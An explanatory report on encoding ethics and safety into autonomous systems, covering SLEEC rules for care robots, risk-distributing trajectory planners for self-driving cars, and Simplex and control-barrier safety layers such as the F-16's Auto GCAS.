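The enforcer goes down the list until it reaches a condition that does not hold, then applies the response from the line above. Here the second exception does not hold, so the robot encourages a patient in pain to finish the exercise. The third exception is true, but it has no effect because it applies only if the first two also hold.

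If the patient stays seated, the robot has already given encouragement by the next evaluation, so it alerts a nurse. But a patient who gives in and starts exercising again no longer triggers the rule. Even more strangely, if someone completes every repetition but hurts a knee on the last one, the first exception does not apply, so the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.

The mealtime rule, which covers a patient who is not ready to eat, has the same structure. Under its last exception, the robot alerts a nurse if the patient is in the dreaming stage of sleep and at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. If a patient at risk is in any other stage, the robot tries to wake them gently, and alerts a nurse only if this has not worked within five minutes.

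De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order of the exercise rule deliberately, so that the robot responds in proportion and separates a passing lack of motivation from a real physical problem before it interrupts a nurse. This order makes sense if the robot can learn about the pain only by asking. However, the physical problem is a condition in the rule that may already be true, and in that case encouraging the patient first gains nothing. They argue that severe problems belong in the robot's default mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules.

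That is a sensible place for an emergency response, which should not depend on how many repetitions a patient has done. But somebody still has to decide which problems are severe, and a moderately injured patient remains subject to the exercise rule. The two parts of the software could also conflict, because obligations from the enforcer take priority over tasks the robot has already planned. The engineers would have to make sure an order to encourage the patient cannot displace a call to the nurse.

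Not everyone who writes SLEEC rules reads "unless" this way. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which the last exception that is true decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Under that reading, the robot would alert a nurse for both patients with a painful knee. The curtain rule gives the same result under either reading, so a team could test its software on this standard example without noticing the difference.

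### What 750 correct results show

De Sanctis and colleagues tested SLEEC@run.time on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it produced the expected obligation in every case. After conditions changed, the obligation took an average of 76.1 milliseconds to reach the robot, and at most 104 milliseconds. In 76 milliseconds the delivery robot would travel about seven centimetres, compared with nine metres while an operator responds. These delays exclude the time a robot needs to interpret its surroundings and to act, because the test software simulated the sensor readings and the robot's actions.

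Evaluating the nine rules, which have 23 clauses in total, took less than 2 of the 76 milliseconds, so speed is not a concern at that size. In further tests with artificial rulebooks of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the number of clauses would make evaluation take about four times as long.

The 750 matches show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right, because the team derived the expected results from the same rules and the same reading of "unless". For example, if a patient in a test case is in pain, has done too few repetitions and has received no encouragement, the expected result is encouragement, and the software passes by producing it.

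The evidence about the rules themselves is thin and comes from the four interviews. All four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC, and the team chose them because they were easy to reach. They were well placed to spot a badly formed rule, but the team did not interview any physiotherapists or patients, who might have been more likely to ask what happens when something hurts.

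The team also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked for input on its screen as the rule required. The prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not follow the five-minute limit for waking a patient.

### Finding faults in the rules before use

Software can find logical faults in a set of rules. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this on a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if the person is lying on the floor, but if the person does not agree to the call, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

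The robot cannot always obey both rules, even though each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute but not before the fourth. A model checker finds such conflicts by examining the rules in pairs.

A second tool checks the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must still be able to do. It found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person on the floor, because an unconscious person cannot agree and the rule treats a lack of agreement as a refusal. To fix this, the engineers have to limit the ban to responsive people and give the robot a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

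Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the smoke alarm conflict by cutting the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This removes the contradiction but weakens the refusal, because the rule would no longer stop the robot from calling one minute after a fully conscious person has said no. An exception for fire would resolve the conflict and leave the refusal intact. The software can verify that either change resolves the conflict, but people have to judge which one respects the person.

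Once the rules are sound, engineers can check the robot's design against them. In one example, the designers had made the robot finish its current task before reacting to an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, and so called for help only after the four minutes had run out. The designers can correct a fault like that before anyone builds the robot.

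Such tools could probably have caught the problem with the painful knee, but only if somebody had thought of it. The second tool can search for unwanted behaviour that the rules fail to prevent, but a person must first describe that behaviour, for example "a patient has a physical problem and the robot does not alert a nurse". The team could then fix the problem fairly simply by writing a separate rule that alerts a nurse about any physical problem and limiting the exercise rule to patients who have none. Without that limit, the robot would alert the nurse and urge the patient to exercise at the same time, because the enforcer evaluates all the rules in parallel.

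Nobody knows how to tell when such a list of unwanted behaviours is long enough. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance.

### Degrees and learned judgements

These rules are rigid partly because their conditions are either met or not met. If the limit is 26°C, a room at 25.9°C has no effect on the robot's behaviour. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A room could then be "too warm" to degree 0.6, and the robot could weigh that against the patient's wish for privacy. However, someone still has to choose the degrees, and nurses may find 0.6 harder to check than a temperature.

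Engineers can also replace the written rules with a trained model. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) presents a governor that uses a small language model trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor reads a description of the task a robot arm is about to perform and calculates a risk score, based mostly on the estimated probability that the task is unsafe. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead.

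The model classified about 73% of the test descriptions correctly. Of the 1,285 that described unacceptable behaviour, it classified 419 as acceptable, about one in three. It was a small model, and a current one would very likely do better, but a list of rules is still easier to inspect. When Arkin's governor blocks an attack, the operator can read which constraint was responsible and dispute it. A risk score of 0.65 gives the operator much less to dispute, and engineers cannot search it for contradictions as they can a set of rules.

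### Hard and soft ethics

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, raise a more basic objection to rules that designers fix in advance. They argue that such rules assume people's ethical expectations are stable, foreseeable and similar from person to person, when in practice expectations differ between individuals and cultures and change with circumstances. A consistent rule can still reflect the values of the wrong people, or values that its users no longer hold.

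One proposal borrows a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It uses "hard ethics" to mean the non-negotiable constraints that law, regulation and safety impose, and "soft ethics" to mean the choices that remain within those limits, where several courses of action may be defensible. Its example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are hard constraints. How closely the drone may approach nesting birds, or how much detail it may record near houses, is a soft question whose answer may change with the season and the neighbourhood. For a hospital's delivery robot, keeping fire doors clear would be a matter of hard ethics, while whether to announce itself aloud at night would be a soft question.

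Autili and colleagues propose that a system should learn people's soft preferences while it operates and settle conflicts between them by negotiation. Designers would specify how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and updates its behaviour, rather than the answers themselves. They would also set hard limits that no agreement may cross. In the drone's case, the negotiation might involve its operators, conservation agencies and local residents, perhaps with software acting on their behalf.

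This proposal overlaps with the work on SLEEC rules, and Gianluca Filippone is an author of both. The rehabilitation robot already accounts for individual preferences, such as a patient's wish to exercise in silence. De Sanctis and colleagues also suggest that a future version could negotiate an obligation with the user. A condition in a rule is usually enough to handle a single patient's wishes. Negotiation becomes useful when people disagree, such as when two patients share a warm room and one wants the door open while the other wants it closed.

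Autili and colleagues say they offer a research agenda, not a concrete solution. Most existing methods of automated negotiation deal with prices, and there is no agreed way to weigh a resident's privacy against a bird's undisturbed nest. It is also unclear who should take part in the negotiation. The drone affects people who do not know it exists, and someone would have to represent them. If the system learns from feedback, whoever gives the most feedback could manipulate it. Designers would also need assurance that a negotiation will end, and a record that lets an auditor reconstruct why it ended as it did.

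The boundary between hard and soft ethics can be disputed. Privacy near houses is partly a matter of preference and partly a matter of data protection law, and a designer who treats it as soft ethics makes a legal right negotiable. Hard limits still need something like Arkin's governor to enforce them. Negotiation also takes time. While the two patients and their robot decide what to do about the door, it has to be either open or closed, so the designers have to choose a default in advance.

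## How are ethical trade-offs written into a planner?

A hospital can give its robot a yes-or-no rule about fire doors because a door is either clear or blocked, but few decisions in traffic fit such a rule. A self-driving car that overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road endangers the cyclist if it passes close, and endangers its own passenger if it moves out towards an oncoming truck. If it waits behind the cyclist, another driver may run into it. A rule against putting anyone at any risk would forbid every move, a failure engineers call the freezing robot problem. A rule with a fixed limit, such as 1.5 metres of clearance, lets the car drive, but it doesn't settle whether 2 metres is better than 1.6 when the extra space brings the car closer to the truck.

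Engineers compare such options with a trajectory planner, software that repeatedly calculates the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. A common type adds up penalties for things like delay and jerky steering on each possible path, then picks the path with the lowest total. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) added penalties for how a path distributes risk among people. They first described the planner in a 2022 preprint of the same title.

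### The four steps

The planner works through the same sequence each time:

1. It samples many possible paths by varying the car's final position in the lane and its final speed. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected and to the car's own occupants.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. The lowest level holds paths that the car cannot physically drive. Above it come paths that lead to a predicted collision, then paths that exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and finally valid paths.
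3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any. For valid paths, the cost combines risk, lost time and discomfort. If there are no valid paths, only risk counts.
4. It drives the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), each path covers two seconds, and the planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second.

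### Risk as probability times harm

Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do them, or R = p × H. A neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment, giving a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it. The planner uses this prediction to calculate the probability that the road user will be in the same place as the car.

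Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible injury). The team fitted this formula to US crash records:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

Here Δv is a road user's change in speed during the crash, and c₂ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The constants differ between people inside vehicles and unprotected people such as cyclists. To find Δv, the planner multiplies the relative speed of the two parties by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of the relative speed and the car's by 6%. The team deliberately left out age, sex and damage to property.

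Both p and H change along a path, so the planner uses the highest value that their product reaches.

### The formulas for distributing risk

Suppose a path gives n road users the risks R₁ to Rₙ. The planner calculates four terms:

- Total risk: T = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is an average, so a lower risk for one person can make up for a higher risk for another.
- Equality: E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users. It is zero if everyone bears the same risk.
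- Worst case: W = (the largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1. This term ignores probability. The researchers trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.
- Responsibility: D = (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ) / n. Each r lies between 0 and just under 1, and is higher the more responsible that road user is for the danger.

With a, b and c as weights, the planner combines them like this:

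Risk cost = aT + bE + cW − aD

The responsibility term, r, reduces how much a person's risk counts in the total. If a cyclist has an r of 0.4, only 60% of the cyclist's risk counts.

The preprint's version of D does not divide by n, which is a serious flaw. With two road users and an r above 0.5, T and D together would improve a path's score as the path became more dangerous for the responsible person. Geisslinger recognises that a badly scaled responsibility term could make the car choose paths that increase someone's risk, and adds the division to prevent this.

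### An example: passing a cyclist

The following numbers are purely illustrative, and much higher than the risks of ordinary driving. They cover only the car's passenger and the cyclist:

| | Pass close | Pass wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| Total risk (T) | 0.0045 | 0.0028 |
| Equality (E) | 0.007 | 0.0024 |

A close pass might give the cyclist a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8, and a wide pass a 0.2% chance of the same harm. If nobody could suffer a greater harm on either path, the worst-case term is the same for both. If nobody has broken a traffic rule, the responsibility term can be left at zero. The ethical planner then passes wide because that path is better on both remaining terms, while a selfish planner, which considers only the passenger, passes close.

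The maximum acceptable risk can rule out both. If the limit were 0.003 per person, the car would stay behind the cyclist, as long as waiting kept everyone's risk below that. Geisslinger simulated a similar case, with a slow scooter ahead and trucks in the oncoming lane. Without a limit, the car overtook because the time saved outweighed the added risk. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, it stayed behind, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking. If every path exceeds the limit, the car must still choose one.

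### The test on 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, a selfish one and a standard one that ignores risk through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. With its principles weighted equally, the ethical planner produced clearly lower peak risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, and similar risks for the car itself. But in the crashes that occurred, the two planners caused similar harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

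Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey and also tried each principle alone. The figures are the sum of H over all crashes:

| Planner | Car's occupants | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
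| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all made the biggest difference, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by almost half. The ethical planner hardly reduced total harm any further, but it more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Harm to the self-driving car's occupants rose by 0.51, while harm to the remaining road users, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07. The shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the self-driving car, which Geisslinger describes, is therefore only part of the change.

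Using only the simplest principle, minimising total risk, led to slightly less harm overall than the mixture of principles and almost as little harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Using only the worst-case principle was nearly as harmful as ignoring risk, perhaps because it avoids severe but unlikely crashes even when that makes milder ones much more likely.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁵ reduced the ethical planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00, a much larger improvement than came from replacing the selfish planner. A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ gave 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed tracks and may run into a car that slows down. Because they cannot react to the car, the responsibility term could not be tested either. The code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

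### Training a network on the same costs

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the total-risk, equality and worst-case terms to train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program, EthicAR, received rewards for making progress, keeping a suitable speed and arriving without a crash. The ethical terms formed a separate cost. Li and Okhrin trained the program to maximize its reward while keeping the expected total cost below a set limit, and the penalty for risk rose whenever the cost exceeded that limit. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, they replayed those moments more often during training.

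Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest cost limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a program trained without any risk cost. The risk to the car itself was also lower than with the selfish version, 0.029 against 0.041. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others makes the car safer too. But with the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, and results varied widely between cases.

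Like the trained governor for robot arms, EthicAR is hard to inspect, because it outputs a target position and speed without listing the costs of the alternatives. Its cost limit also applies to an average, so the network could meet the limit and still take a large risk on one occasion. The maximum acceptable risk, by contrast, applies to each path.

### Whose view of the risk?

Both systems estimate risk from the information available to their own car. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that the same situation can be riskier from another road user's perspective. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower car and cuts in from that car's blind spot. The self-driving car has tracked the other vehicle for several seconds and can predict its movements well, so it calculates a low risk. The other driver has not seen the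 self-driving car coming and cannot predict what it will do.

Their planner therefore estimates risk from the car's perspective and from that of the other road users. It can minimise either estimate or the average of the two, which they call collective risk. In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising collective risk rather than risk from the car's perspective alone raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the others' perspective gave the worst overall result, because it put the car at so much risk. At one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they could not.

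Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the 2023 planner ignores differences between road users in both uncertainty and severity. They seem to be wrong about severity, since the planner's harm formula assigns a cyclist far more harm than the car from the same collision. They are right about uncertainty, but their remedy is rough. Good models of what other drivers know do not exist yet, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. The percentages depend on those settings and may be quite different in real traffic.

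### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, and say that society should agree on them. Equal weights can lead to absurd choices. For example, a different path for the close pass might raise the passenger's risk from 0.001 to 0.007 without making the cyclist any safer. The total-risk term would rise from 0.0045 to 0.0075, but the equality term would fall from 0.007 to 0.001, so their sum would fall. If the other costs were the same, the planner would choose the more dangerous path. This can happen whenever the weight for equality is more than half the weight for total risk.

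The survey weights avoid this problem. Geisslinger asked 247 people nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing risk among imaginary road users. Following Rawls, Geisslinger did not tell participants which road user they would be. Their answers gave average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst case and 11.7% for equality. But the participants were not a representative sample, and they disagreed widely, especially about the worst case. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise between their views and does not represent a consensus.

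If manufacturers make the choice, they may favour passengers to attract buyers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred to ride in one that put their own safety first. EU rules do not allow a fully automated car to put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside, but they still allow many possible weights.

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair argue in a book that regulators should consider both public opinion and moral theory. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, broadly agrees but wants engineers involved, because regulators need rules that software can carry out. Hölzer also warns that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, and recommends that cars brake by default in an emergency instead of swerving. That rule would determine in advance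 what a car does in some emergencies, but not how much room it gives a cyclist on an ordinary trip.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) had already replied to the planner in the journal that published it, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues, describing the wider debate, report the objection that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can conflict. Geisslinger's examples show that following a single principle can produce very bad results. A planner that followed only equality would choose a certain collision with the greatest possible harm for two people over a 10% chance of slight harm for one of them. Combining principles makes such results less likely, but the weights then determine which principle prevails.

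### Should responsibility reduce protection?

Geisslinger and colleagues think it fair to consider who created a danger. They also hope that doing so will discourage pedestrians who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping in front of one. To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area that each road user can legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, for example because the cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the planner raises the cyclist's r. Motor vehicles always have a small r because their mass and speed endanger others.

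This can reverse the decision in the overtaking example. With the survey weights, the car passes close once the cyclist's r exceeds about 0.85, which exposes the cyclist to five times the risk of the wide pass. The researchers have not determined how high r should be for any particular violation.

They concede that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. Geisslinger adds the case of a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle the self-driving car cannot detect. The planner may wrongly assign responsibility to that driver. The responsibility term probably would not deter carelessness either, since people who ignore the risk of being run over are unlikely to change their behavior because of a car's software. Designers can omit the term and keep the rest of the planner, as Li and Okhrin did. Courts and insurers can still assign blame after a crash, when there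 is time to consider why people acted as they did.

### Errors in prediction

Suppose the neural network estimates the chance of hitting the cyclist on the close pass at 0.1% instead of the true 1%. The cyclist's calculated risk falls from 0.008 to 0.0008. If nothing else changes, total risk becomes 0.0009 and the equality term 0.0002, so the close pass looks better than the wide one. The close pass also falls below the limit of 0.003, so the planner chooses the path that is worse for the cyclist.

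Tolksdorf and colleagues found such errors when they used Wale-Net, the prediction network from Geisslinger's thesis. It often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments it predicted. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they instead assumed that the road user would keep the same speed and rate of turn.

Geisslinger acknowledges that Wale-Net's predictions can extend beyond the edge of the road, which makes the planner underestimate the risk of collisions on the road. The risk estimate also accounts only for uncertainty about how other road users will move, not for mistakes in detecting or locating them. If a car's sensors detect some groups of people less reliably, those people receive less protection, even though the formulas treat everyone alike. Li and Okhrin avoided this by assuming reliable perception. For pedestrians and cyclists,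 they calculated risk from recorded future movements with random noise added, which a car on the road would not have.

### Use in real cars

All these tests took place in simulation. According to TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), the university planned to test the planner on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR. Geisslinger's thesis, accepted in April 2024, still describes road testing as future work. The prototype was too slow for a car, which needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. On a single laptop processor core, it took about 2.7 milliseconds per path, or 0.27 seconds for 100 paths. Faster code and parallel processing would probably solve that.

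Every planner distributes risk in some way, if only through the distance it keeps from trucks and cyclists, but none of these studies documents a production car with explicit weights for total risk, equality or the worst case. Geisslinger notes that manufacturers' safety reports have been largely voluntary, and that existing rules provide no way to check whether a planner meets ethical requirements. One proposal is to make manufacturers disclose how they meet such requirements. Another is to test finished cars in scenarios where the ethical principles favour different paths. A regulator could then measure how much room a car gives a cyclist when a truck is approaching, without seeing the car's code.

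## How can a safety layer overrule an unreliable controller?

A planner that relies on a neural network's predictions will sometimes choose a dangerous path, and nobody can test it in every situation. In commercial aviation, developers have to show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. No realistic amount of trial driving or flying could show that for a neural network. Engineers can instead leave the complicated controller unchanged and add a safety layer, a simple, trusted component that takes over when the main controller is about to move the system out of the safe region.

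*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a safety layer receives the machine's current state and the command that the main controller proposes. The layer passes on safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Arkin's governor for armed drones also checks commands before they are carried out, but it checks them against laws and orders, while a safety layer usually checks physical quantities such as distance and speed.

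The layer does not depend on how the main controller arrived at its command, so developers can update the controller without verifying the layer again. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and that they should not use a safety layer where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the Simplex architecture in the mid-1990s. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a neural network that drives a car, with a simple backup that engineers have verified, such as a program that only brakes. A decision module monitors the car and switches between the two controllers.

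The module has to switch before the car is in trouble. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. The recoverable states make up the safe region, and the module repeats the same check in every control cycle:

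1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The module calculates where the machine would be one time step later.
3. It checks whether that state is still recoverable.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it gives control to the backup.

For the third step, engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, which is difficult for complicated machines, or the module can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. The simulation checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as a standstill for a car or a clear circling path for an aeroplane. Simulation adapts more easily to new surroundings, but small errors matter more the longer the simulated manoeuvre lasts.

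### Where a car has to switch

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration:

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

If the layer needs 0.1 seconds to react, the car travels another 2 metres first. The module therefore has to switch when the obstacle is at least 35.3 metres away. At 10 metres a second, 9.3 metres would be enough.

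This assumes the car holds its speed during the 0.1 seconds. If the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² in that time, the car needs about 36.4 metres in all. A common solution, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the safe region by a margin based on the length of a time step and how fast the machine's state can change.

The module also needs a rule for giving control back. If it does so as soon as the car re-enters the safe region, the main controller may accelerate at once, and the car will jerk between braking and driving, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. To prevent this, the backup can keep control until a separate condition holds, such as when the car has stopped or an operator has investigated the problem. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back only when the system is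 safe and stable.

### Control barrier functions

A safety layer can also intervene gradually. Engineers define a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/12, which is the number of metres the car has to spare. Every command must then satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and a is a positive constant. When the car has plenty of room, h is large and may shrink quickly. As the room runs out, h has to shrink more slowly, and at the edge of the safe region it must not shrink at all. A car that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there, if the brakes can always deliver what the condition requires. We call h a control barrier function if some available command always satisfies the condition.

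For this car, the condition limits the acceleration to 6 × (a·h/v − 1). With a set to 0.5 per second, a car that is still doing 20 metres a second faces these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Room to spare (h) | What the condition allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 66.7 m | Acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | No acceleration |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | Braking at 3 m/s² or harder |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 6 m/s² |

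The table leaves out the layer's reaction time. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the layer picks the one closest to what the main controller proposed. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out this standard version, which minimises the squared difference between the two commands. At 53.3 metres, the layer raises proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s² but leaves proposed braking of 4 m/s² unchanged.

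The constant a determines how early the layer intervenes. If a is 2, the car can keep accelerating until the obstacle is 43.3 metres away, and the layer then has to brake much more abruptly than it would with the lower value. Passengers would probably prefer the lower value, though an impatient driver would probably prefer the higher one.

The Robotarium, a remotely accessible robotics laboratory, uses this method to run programs that strangers upload to control its small wheeled robots. Hobbs and colleagues report that checking every program beforehand would take far too long, so a barrier function keeps the robots from colliding while letting them follow the program as closely as possible.

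Finding a good h is the hard part. For a car and a wall, h can be written in one line, but for a machine with many moving parts it can be very difficult to find. The layer can also interfere with the task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies machines that would reach their goal without the layer but may stop elsewhere or repeat the same loop when it is added. For example, a delivery robot whose destination lies directly behind a pillar could stop safely in front of the pillar and never reach the destination.

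Researchers disagree about whether Simplex or barrier functions run more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with Simplex and recommend barrier functions as a remedy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes chatter to safety filters, which include barrier functions, and favors Simplex for machines with little computing power. Which one runs more smoothly probably depends on the machine and on how often its computer updates the command.

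### Layers for learned controllers

For a controller that learns by trial and error, engineers often call the safety layer a shield. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes shields from Simplex because a shield rejects or modifies individual actions that would take the system out of the safe region, without necessarily replacing the controller. A shield can work during training as well as afterwards, so a robot can learn to avoid people without first hitting them. Engineers can instead subtract points for dangerous behaviour during training, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such penalties are hard to set correctly and do not guarantee safety once the robot is in use. A shield checks every action, whereas the driving program EthicAR limits average risk. How best to combine shields with training was still an open question when Hobbs and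 colleagues wrote.

The backup can be a learned controller too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In such designs, the backup proposes a complete escape plan, and the module accepts it only if it passes a safety check. If the next plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

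Recent work is mostly about the safe region, the set of states from which the backup can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* argues that the quality of the switching depends on how well engineers can describe this region. If they include too few states, the backup takes over unnecessarily, and the machine loses much of what the learned controller was supposed to add. The paper's method does part of the calculation at the design stage and constructs the region that fits the current context while the machine runs.

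### A fighter jet that overrules its pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety layer for which the unreliable controller is a human pilot. It takes the controls when the pilot is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths result from crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

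In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

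The system works like Simplex with a simulated backup manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and climbs at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the jet is clear. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots know from training.

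The developers ranked three requirements:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. It must not start during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system must leave pilots free to land, fly low and fight.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Hobbs and colleagues say that putting collision avoidance last in the system's order of priorities was critical to its acceptance. Service to America Medals, an award programme for US government employees, reports that pilots at first resisted the system because they feared losing control and getting nuisance alerts. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

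This is also why Auto GCAS acts at the last moment. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the delay gives the system some evidence that the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, although it has no sensor for any of these.

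Acting late leaves little room for errors in the map or the predicted path. Pilots can choose between a normal buffer and a smaller one, which permits lower flying but protects them less. They can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more. However, a disoriented pilot who feels sure that the jet is level could interrupt a necessary recovery.

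### How many pilots has it saved?

The system entered service in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. An earlier count from the laboratory was ten aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* described the F-16 system as still being expanded and upgraded but gave no new total.

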